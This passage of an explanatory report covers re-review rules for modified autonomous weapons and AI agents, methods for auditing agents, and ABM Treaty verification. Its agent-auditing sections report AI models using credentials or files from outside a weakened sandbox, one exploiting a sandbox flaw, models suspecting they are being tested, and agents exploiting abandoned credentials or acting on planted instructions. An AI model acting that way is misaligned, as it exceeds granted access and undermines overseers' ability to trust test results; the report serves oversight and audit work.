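The service that wants the change also makes the first judgment about whether it needs approval. It can ask the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice, but the group advises only when asked. Breaking Defense described the group and a new flowchart as useful additions to the 2023 version, which imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The flowchart helps officials find which rule applies, but it can't determine how much change makes a system "substantially" different.

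A change too small for senior review can still require testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, the services must test any further changes to make sure those changes have not weakened critical safety features. The SM-6 shows the limits of relying on this requirement, since the Navy kept the missile's anti-ship mode in service while the Pentagon's testing office was still asking for realistic trials.

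Some weapons could gain autonomy without any engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some can already operate fully autonomously and that only policy keeps them semi-autonomous. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Autonomous attack would then be a dormant function, and a commander would need approval under the directive to drop the operator's confirmation.

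The directive is harder to apply to groups of targets. An operator may send a semi-autonomous weapon after "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not after a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether drones that then search for the tanks one by one are completing the operator's order or choosing their own targets.

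The public can't see how officials have resolved such questions. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and then review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Officials may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it.

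The content of the revision is therefore unknown, but the White House wanted faster deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, quoted the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" in a letter to Hegseth on June 12. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews could lead to American troops being killed by their own side's weapons. The United States could also lose its bases in an allied country if an accident killed civilians there, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked for answers by June 26.

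Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the last update in 2023 as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military had its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Those reasons are a fair response to concerns about malfunctions, but they are less reassuring about scope creep, because a weapon can work reliably against targets that nobody reviewed.

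A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select targets by themselves.

Changing the rules may matter less than following them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on Pentagon AI projects that included weapons for recognizing targets. Officials said the projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, which does require weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles.

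### The Senate's proposal

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would write a version of the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. According to Liang, the draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and would set up a central repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such records would help an auditor find growth in a weapon's functions that no one had reported as a change.

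The committee's draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, though the draft may differ in detail. The bill's most useful innovation is that each approval would expire after three years. The Pentagon would then have to review a deployed weapon as if it had never been deployed, even if nobody had noticed a change.

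Other parts of the bill are looser than the directive:

- One official, the under secretary for research and engineering, would approve a weapon before development. Before fielding, the same official would only have to consult the vice chairman. The under secretary for policy would lose their vote.
- A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved too. This has the same vagueness as "substantially differ", and here the vague term decides which weapons escape review.
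- The exemption for intercepting attacks would no longer require "local defense" or the protection of people, so it could cover a much larger area.
- Exempt weapons would also escape the bill's testing requirements, although the Pentagon's own rules might still require tests.

The bill is stricter on cyber capabilities than the directive, since it excludes only those "reasonably judged to be non-lethal". An automated tool that could crash a power grid might therefore need review, while one that steals files would not.

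The similar-variant rule could allow a chain of small changes. Suppose weapon A is approved, and B counts as approved because it is similar to A. The Navy might then build C, which is similar to B but quite different from A. On a literal reading, C needs its own review, because the rule applies only to variants of a weapon that officials have actually verified, and they never verified B. But B is also to be "treated as verified" under the bill, so the Navy could argue that C doesn't need a review.

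In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of their bill, Coons and Reed (2026) argue that the United States must move fast because China and Russia are adopting military AI quickly, but that "speed must be matched with care". The Pentagon's testing office would be responsible for much of that care. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have to test more weapons with far fewer people.

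On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating the defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who calls that a "big change". The extension would address a gap, because the directive's triggers apply only to weapons, and an AI model that suggests targets to a planner is not itself a weapon.

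### Recording delay as a risk

While Congress debated stronger reviews, Hegseth was trying to speed up approvals for weapons that stop drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported on October 2 that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". A memorandum dated November 5 went further, directing senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

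There is a good argument for keeping such records, because most approval systems don't measure the harm caused by delay. Unauthorized drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and a reviewer who delays a jammer's approval by six months may never learn that a drone got through in the meantime.

But the reported instructions cover only one kind of mistake. Officials will notice that refusing a weapon creates a record superiors can hold against them, while approving one that later jams a rescue helicopter's navigation creates no matching entry for "risk of action". A fairer log would record both kinds of mistake, along with what any delayed review found. If a two-month delay uncovered a fault that could have brought down an airliner, the log should include that fault as well as the two months of risk.

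The memorandum also says completed legal reviews should go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. An earlier version sent them through a deputy general counsel. The adviser works for the organization that wants weapons quickly, but nothing in the reported text lets the adviser change the reviews.

The memorandum may have little effect on Directive 3000.09, because many counter-drone weapons defend a base against equipment and are already exempt from senior review. It puts more pressure on the approvals that exempt weapons still need, which are the only checks left before someone uses them.

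### Weapons law, medical software, EU law and trading rules

Other fields have the same problem, and their rules differ in what triggers a review, who decides and what evidence they need:

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or countermeasures; or use outside an exemption | Senior Pentagon officials | Test results, legal review, training and monitoring plans |
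| Article 36 | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | The state that wants it | A legal assessment, usually secret |
| FDA change control plan | A significant change that the approved plan does not cover | The FDA, before release | Test results against limits set in advance |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose | Usually the company that supplies the system | Technical documentation and a new conformity assessment |
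| RTS 6 | A "substantial update" to a trading algorithm | A person chosen by the firm's senior management | Tests, plus a record of each material change |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article also covers a new "method of warfare", so a new way of using an old weapon could need a review. It does not mention modified weapons, but a 2006 International Committee of the Red Cross guide includes them. The United States never joined the protocol, but its own policy requires similar legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies them to modifications.

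An Article 36 review covers only whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use. Enemy warships are generally lawful targets in war, so a lawyer could approve an air defense missile's new anti-ship mode without considering whether the original approval covered it. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom know whether one took place.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt more directly with software that changes often. Normally, a medical device manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes each future change, how the manufacturer will test it and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without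 a new clearance.

Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan, which sets limits on changes in advance, might let it update the software quickly by retraining it on scans from new hospitals, provided the software still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to add tumor detection, because that would be a new intended use.

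The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as ones that screen job applicants. A "substantial modification" to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that its supplier planned and documented in advance do not count. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's legal duties.

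In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The act does not cover AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Software used solely for cybersecurity will also generally fall outside the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, so a company could add outside queries to its network-defense agent without triggering a new assessment.

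Since January 2018, RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, has required trading firms to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and to have a designated person authorize the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions. For every material change, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Once a year it must review its systems as a whole, and its internal auditors must check the resulting report.

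Under RTS 6, the firm that profits from the algorithm makes almost every decision, so the person authorizing an update may welcome one that makes money at other traders' expense. Of the five rules, only the FDA's normally requires someone outside the organization to approve a significant change before release.

### Changes that each stay below the trigger

A rule that requires approval only for "substantial" changes lets owners fix bugs without seeking approval, but it also lets them change a system a great deal in small steps. Suppose a rule requires review when a missile's range grows by more than 25%, and engineers extend the range by 10% ten times. If they compare each version with the previous one, they never need a review, even though the final range is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original. Comparing each version with the one officials approved would trigger a review at the third extension,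 because 1.1³ ≈ 1.33.

Directive 3000.09 rightly uses the approved weapon as its baseline. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA more explicitly tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared and to consider all the changes since then together. But a baseline helps only if someone keeps it and does the comparison, and an engineer making the tenth small change may never have seen the original approval. RTS 6's change records would make that comparison possible, and the expiry date in Coons and Reed's bill would force someone to make it. Even so, a weapon updated weekly could receive about 156 updates before the three-year expiry date.

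A numerical threshold is easier to apply than the word "substantial", but it can measure the wrong thing. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the legal duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company could teach a model to attack networks with far less computing power than that, and connecting an existing model to a new tool requires no training.

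The owner of a defensive system could require fresh approval for certain kinds of change, whatever their size, such as a new type of target or a new action on someone else's property. The ship-defense system would then need a review before anyone could fire it at a launcher on shore, whether the operator or the software chose the target. People would still argue about what counts as a new type, but that is easier to settle than whether a difference is substantial.

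Stricter rules on when target changes need fresh approval would leave room to speed up other changes. Enemies can alter their jamming in weeks, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be outdated within six months. Under the directive, a substantial change in expected countermeasures requires two senior reviews, even if the weapon is only doing its original job against better jamming. A plan like the FDA's would suit that case well. Officials could approve a test in advance, such as checking that the updated system still ignores recorded tracks of civilian aircraft, and let engineers release any update that passes, as long as it doesn't add a target.

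This would not help if an enemy used a kind of weapon that nobody had planned for. The deputy secretary's waiver exists for such emergencies, but the directive sets no end date for it. If waivers expired after 30 days unless the usual officials renewed them, a crew could still defend itself at once, and no emergency permission would become permanent just because everyone forgot about it.

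## Auditing an agent for new actions

Rules that require fresh approval when a system changes work only if someone notices the change. An AI agent can change through a new model, an edited tool description or something it stored in its own memory, and the people who run it may not regard any of these as a new version. An auditor compares what the agent can do and has done with what its owner approved.

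The network-defense agent with the written manifest is permitted to isolate office computers and block outside addresses. Suppose it has been running for a year, and its supplier has released several updates.

### Keeping a signed record of the approved version

The auditor needs a record of the version of the agent that the head of security first approved. It should contain the model's name and version, the agent's full instructions, a digital fingerprint of each tool's code and description, and the manifest. The head of security signs the record digitally, using software that computes a code from the text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

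The signature is good evidence of what the head of security approved, but it doesn't show that the approved version is running. Knight Capital's engineers approved new code but missed one of eight servers when they installed it. The auditor therefore has to recompute the fingerprints on every machine. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes automating this check. An agent's identity would depend on the signature of its current code and model, and software would check that signature each time the agent did something critical. An altered agent could then lose its access at once.

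The company can fingerprint a model only if it holds the model's files. If it rents the model over the internet, it can record the version name but has to trust the provider not to change the model without changing the name. Many companies don't keep a record of version names. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists model version history among the records its customers lack.

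An agent that keeps notes between sessions can also change without a software release. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues), a June 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a user's preference for fast checkout could build up over many conversations into permission to skip confirming a purchase. It also cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorization. The signed record should therefore include the agent's memory at the time of approval, or the company should clear the memory regularly.

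### Comparing each release with the first and the last

Suppose the supplier adjusts the limits on isolating computers in each release. The number of computers the agent can keep isolated at the same time without approval is the hourly limit multiplied by the number of hours each isolation lasts.

| Version | Isolations an hour | Hours each | Most computers isolated at once | Added since the last version | Added since version 1 |
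|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 24 |

No single release adds more than eight computers to the number the agent can isolate, so a busy reviewer could reasonably approve each release. But only a comparison with version 1 shows that version 5 can isolate four times as many computers as the head of security originally accepted.

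An audit still needs to compare each version with the one before it. If version 2 drops an action and version 3 restores it, comparing version 3 only with version 1 won't show the action as new. But the restored code may no longer work safely, because nobody has tested it with the changes made in between.

If the head of security knowingly approves version 3, the company should sign a second record and keep the first. Otherwise, later changes will be measured only from the new baseline of 18 computers, and after a few such approvals nobody will be able to see how much the agent has changed in total.

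A solver can find newly permitted requests in a manifest, but neither it nor a line-by-line comparison detects new behavior within the same permissions. For example, if a new model isolates computers at the slightest suspicion, every line of the record except the model's name may be identical. The auditor has to look for such changes in the logs.

### Checking the logs for actions outside the record

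When an agent logs in with an employee's credentials, an auditor can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about this practice in March. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

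For each request, the log should also record the agent's version, the exact target, the permission that covered the request, and whether the software allowed it. Ding and colleagues describe DEMM-Bench, a test that scores whether such records are complete enough to reconstruct who authorized what. The auditor also needs to know what the agent had read beforehand, because a forbidden request may have come from an instruction that an attacker planted.

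In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity agency) published the latest official guidance, which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition excludes actions caused by planted instructions, much as scope creep excludes misuse by outsiders.

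Refused requests are also worth reading because they record near misses. If the agent tried 40 times in a month to isolate a payroll server and the software refused each time, no harm was done, but the company has learned that a single check protects the server.

A night's log may be too long for anyone to read, so software should compare every entry with the manifest and report the mismatches. CISA published general logging guidance for federal agencies in August. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes the guidance's main question as whether an agency can use its logs when it is attacked. Amazon Web Services warns that evidence will not exist unless someone collected it before the incident.

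Logs also omit anything the agent does through an unrecorded route. The three agencies recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway and limiting it to a list of approved destinations. The auditor can test for gaps by having the agent isolate a spare computer, then checking the logs for the entry.

### How a tamper-evident log works

An agent that can edit its own log might hide what it did, and so might an employee who made a mistake. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable:

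1. The software writes an entry and computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character of the entry changes.
2. It writes the next entry and computes a fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint together.
3. It repeats this for every entry, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it.
4. Once an hour, it sends the newest fingerprint to someone outside the company's control, such as an outside auditor.

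If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches. They could recompute that fingerprint and all the later ones, but the result would differ from the copy the outside auditor holds. The auditor can detect the change without having read any of the entries.

Several of the designs that Ding and colleagues describe use a Merkle log, which arranges the fingerprints in a tree. An auditor needs only about 20 fingerprints to confirm that an entry is in a log of a million, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

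These methods reveal tampering but don't prevent it. Someone could still rewrite the last hour's entries before the software sends out the next fingerprint, and the methods can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. The program that carries out the agent's requests, rather than the model, should therefore write the log.

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) asked how agents could log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. A program can record an action as it happens, but an agent's intent usually has to come from the model's own account, which may be wrong. A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody has changed the account since it was recorded, but not that the account is true.

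Permanent logs also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted, as Ding and colleagues point out. The company could keep personal details in a separate file and put only the file's fingerprint in the log. It could then delete the file without breaking the chain, but a later auditor could no longer see what the file contained.

### Withdrawing unused permissions

Next, the auditor lists every permission with the date the agent last used it. The owner should justify or withdraw any permission the agent has not used since the previous audit. Lack of use is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't need a permission, especially one meant for emergencies. The dates also don't show whether a permission the agent uses every night is much broader than its work requires.

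Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of auditing. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 research works and concluded that the field has ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically, let them expire, or audit whether a permission was still valid when an agent used it. Only 72 of the works (17%) dealt with what authorizes an agent's stored information to influence its actions, while 88 (20%) covered auditing and 27 (6%) covered any way to undo a change.

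Those figures describe research, not commercial products, and Ding and colleagues present their collection as an overview of a chosen area, not a complete count. To look for counterexamples, they ran fifteen extra rounds of searching aimed at governance and related fields, which raised the share of works on governance from about a sixth to a third.

They also describe some promising exceptions. In one design, a helper agent's authority expires within a fixed time after the agent that launched it stops responding. Another limits authority by the number of actions instead of by time, which matters because agents are fast. An agent making 50 requests a second could make 3,000 under a one-minute permission, but only 10 under a limit of 10 actions.

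Deleting a line from the manifest may not be enough. In its August post, NIST warns that anyone who obtains a long-lived access key can use it, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. The company also has to cancel the key at the system that accepts it, then try the key and confirm that it fails. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens.

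Restoring an older version of the agent can undo this work. Ding and colleagues report that an agent restarted from a saved copy may resend its requests in slightly different words, which can duplicate a payment or revive a permission that was already used up. The auditor should repeat the check on canceled keys after any restoration.

### Searching for dormant functions

A dormant function doesn't appear in the logs until someone or something switches it on, so the auditor has to inspect what is installed, including old code, settings that activate it, and functions of connected tools that the manifest doesn't list. Software can list the parts of a program that never ran during a month of normal work. Engineers can then remove each part, or explain why it should stay and test what happens when it runs.

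The search should include passwords and security gaps within the agent's reach. A forgotten administrator password on the agent's server, for example, is in effect a dormant function, though nobody designed it as one. NIST warns that an agent may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access, and the three agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

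This inspection works for ordinary code but not for the model, because nobody can read a list of skills from a model's files. Testers have to try to elicit the skills, and a failed attempt may only mean that they asked in the wrong way. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems test an agent's controls before anyone relies on the controls. But they recommend using AI testers only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems.

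### Testing again after a model change

The company should repeat its tests whenever the model changes, even if the instructions, tools and permissions stay the same. A test that finds no new actions is hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many trials it ran.

Suppose the agent takes a forbidden action in a fraction p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

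(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of forbidden actions is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An agent that makes 1,000 requests a night and takes a forbidden action every third night on average would still have about a 37% chance of passing this test. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

A single forbidden action raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials. If the supplier fixes the fault, the auditor should run new trials. A clean result on the old ones would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the fix may work only on those cases.

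Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 situations repeated 30 times each, and the agent nearly always reacts to a situation in the same way, the repeats add little evidence beyond running each situation once. The bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

### When the trials don't resemble real use

The bound applies only to conditions like the ones in the test. Suppose 2% of the agent's real requests come during a network failure, when its usual tools don't work and it has more reason to look for another way. If none of the 3,000 trials includes a failure, they provide no direct evidence about those requests. In the worst case, the agent would overstep every time, and the overall bound would be

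0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

This allows about 21,000 forbidden actions in a million requests, instead of 1,000. The worst case is unlikely, but the 3,000 clean trials can't rule it out.

Adding 300 clean trials during simulated failures would put an upper bound of 1% on the rate in that situation and lower the overall bound to about 0.12%. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%. These 300 trials would be far more useful than another 3,000 on ordinary nights. The auditor can find neglected situations by comparing the test cases with the agent's real logs, though a situation that has never occurred won't be in either.

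Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a trial weaker evidence of good behavior in use. In one UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96% of cases.

### Comparing the same test across releases

Repeating one test on several models can show whether a kind of overstepping is becoming more common. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment) and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the release of Mythos 5.2.

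The drop from 39% to about 3% is too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size, but the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% may be. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios per model, that gap would be two scenarios, and chance could easily produce one several times as large.

A company choosing between these models has good reason to prefer either of the newer ones to Mythos 5. But a rate of 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, and a lower rate doesn't make the action permitted. Because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the figure can't be used to predict how often the model would do this behind normal protections. To measure that rate, an auditor would have to test the agent with the company's own controls on.

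### What official guidance covers

The three agencies' ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say some may also suit companies that use such agents. Besides limiting access, the agencies advise organizations to secure their monitoring systems, keep evidence after an incident, and strengthen containment before restarting an agent.

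NIST's work on agent identity is closer to what the company in the example needs. Booth and colleagues proposed a project covering five areas:

- identifying agents
- authorizing them
- linking them to the people they act for
- logging what they do
- tracking the data they use

One use the paper suggests is an agent that analyzes security information and takes action. The paper's five areas do not include withdrawing permissions, but it asks how to revoke an agent's keys and names an existing standard that could help. The first phase would also exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

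The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10 conference session. NIST published a second post on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on October 27, but the conference listing still described the demonstration project as planned. Companies can follow NIST's advice on separate identities and short-lived keys now, since the underlying standards exist, but they don't yet have the detailed guide that the project is meant to produce.

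### Who should audit

Someone who doesn't report to the team that runs the agent should compare each release with the first record and decide whether it needs fresh approval. The team knows the tools and can fix problems the same day, but it also has the most to lose from a delay, and its members may have stopped noticing habits that would surprise a newcomer. Amazon Web Services recommends giving every agent identity a human owner who understands both its technical and its business role. The auditor could question that owner about each permission.

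The three agencies also advise AI developers to work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. A second group running different tests makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same problem. Anthropic reported that an outside partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff would have missed the flaw.

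A full outside audit of every weekly update would cost too much for most companies. The company in the example could have its staff check each release and bring in outsiders once a year, after a change of model, and whenever an update adds an action on someone else's property. The outsiders would need the first signed record, their own copies of the log fingerprints, and permission to run trials that the company has not seen. If they receive only the company's summary, they can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the company left out failed trials.

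## What outsiders can verify: the evidence from missile treaties

Unlike an auditor hired by a company, a rival government normally can't ask to see the company's records or run its software. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge from a distance whether each other's air defenses were still only air defenses. They relied mainly on what their treaties called national technical means, such as satellites and radars that could observe weapons without anyone entering the country.

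### Article VI of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defenses against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles that carry nuclear warheads. Many officials expected that if either country built a nationwide defense, the other would build more missiles to overcome it. From 1974, each country could have one site with up to 100 interceptors. The treaty did not limit ordinary air defenses, and the Soviet Union had thousands of air defense missiles. Secretly upgrading them to intercept ballistic missiles could have made the limit of 100 meaningless.

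Article VI therefore prohibited both countries from giving their other missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and from testing them "in an ABM mode". (Such an upgrade would still have been defensive, but detecting it from outside is the same kind of problem as detecting an added offensive function.) Outsiders can't see what a weapon is capable of, but they can use satellites and radars to watch what its owner does at a test range.

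The treaty did not define an ABM-mode test, so the United States announced its own reading, recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A missile would count as tested in an ABM mode if it flew in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, flew too high to intercept the targets air defenses are meant for, or flew against a target on a strategic missile's flight path. A radar would count if it measured such a target during reentry, the final descent through the atmosphere. Radars used for range safety or for recording test data were exempt.

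That exemption soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974, American observers came to believe that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air defense system was tracking strategic missiles in flight. A State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) gives three possible explanations: the Soviets were recording precise test data, upgrading the SA-5, or collecting data for a new weapon. An upgrade would have required much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the system, and the Americans saw no such changes. When they raised the matter, the Soviets denied any ABM-mode testing and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars to record test data. The tracking stopped a short time later.

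The two governments then closed the gap through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled compliance disputes. Under the commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978), neither country would use air defense radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles, even to record data. They would also avoid testing air defense and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time. Both countries gave up some harmless uses of their radars so that an observer would no longer have to guess a radar's purpose.

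These checks were available to governments but not to the public. The commission met in private, and in 2000 the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* still described the 1978 definition as classified.

The ban on capabilities remained hard to check. In a 1987 document, since declassified, the CIA wrote that whether Soviet air defenses had gained the forbidden capability "has proven difficult to determine". A rule about location was much easier to apply. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. Satellite images showed that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, did neither. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was built to track objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989.

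### The 1997 limits on speed and range

By the 1990s, the United States wanted better defenses against shorter-range missiles like the ones Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty allowed such defenses but didn't define which missiles counted as strategic. The shortest-range missile that both sides had counted as strategic, the Soviet SS-N-5, had a range of only 1,400 kilometers. China had since built a regional missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometers.

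A ballistic missile's range depends mostly on its speed when its engine stops. Ignoring the air and the height at which that happens, the lowest speed that will carry it a distance d is about

v = 11.2 km/s × √(s / (1 + s)), where s = sin(d / 2R)

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers, and the angle is in radians.

| Missile | Range | Lowest speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-N-5 | 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s |
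| CSS-2 | 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s |
| Typical intercontinental missile | 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |

The United States proposed that a defense should count as an ABM system only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. Russia objected that a system could have that ability without demonstrating it. Russia wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometers per second, which would have ruled out two Navy options with speeds between 4 and 4.8 kilometers per second.

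They compromised in September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second in tests would comply automatically if their test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometers per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometers. Both target limits are necessary because a fast missile fired steeply upward can land close to where it started.

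The *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) set the same target limits for faster interceptors and banned basing them in space. Even if its faster interceptors met the limits, each country still had to decide whether they complied with the treaty.

A missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in all its launches, so its owner couldn't avoid the limits by calling it an ordinary air defense missile the next time.

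Limits on tests were easier to verify than limits on designs, because the other country could measure a target's speed and range with its own radars. A military is also unlikely to rely on an untested interceptor to defend its cities. But test limits also suited the United States because they let it keep developing systems that might have some untested ability against Russian missiles. To reassure Russia, the two sides agreed to exchange technical data and announce tests in advance.

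Russia's objection was a good one. In November 2020, long after the treaty had ended, an American destroyer shot down a target representing an intercontinental missile with an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor developed against shorter-range missiles. Someone who had judged the interceptor only by its earlier tests would have classified it as a regional defense. The test doesn't show how long the interceptor had been capable of this, or how much its software had to change beforehand.

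The Pentagon had its own, stricter trigger for review. According to the Congressional Research Service, a planned test against a target faster than 2 kilometers per second, or with an interception above 40 kilometers, required a closer check against the 1978 definition. Exceeding either limit was not in itself a violation.

### How the ABM limits ended

The 1997 agreements never took effect, because President Clinton never sent them to the Senate. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty. In the remarks reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defenses against terrorists and "rogue" states. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2002).

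The limits therefore ended because one country openly wanted what they prohibited. Better verification would not have kept them in place, although Russia did have six months' notice that they would end.

### The launchers at Aegis Ashore

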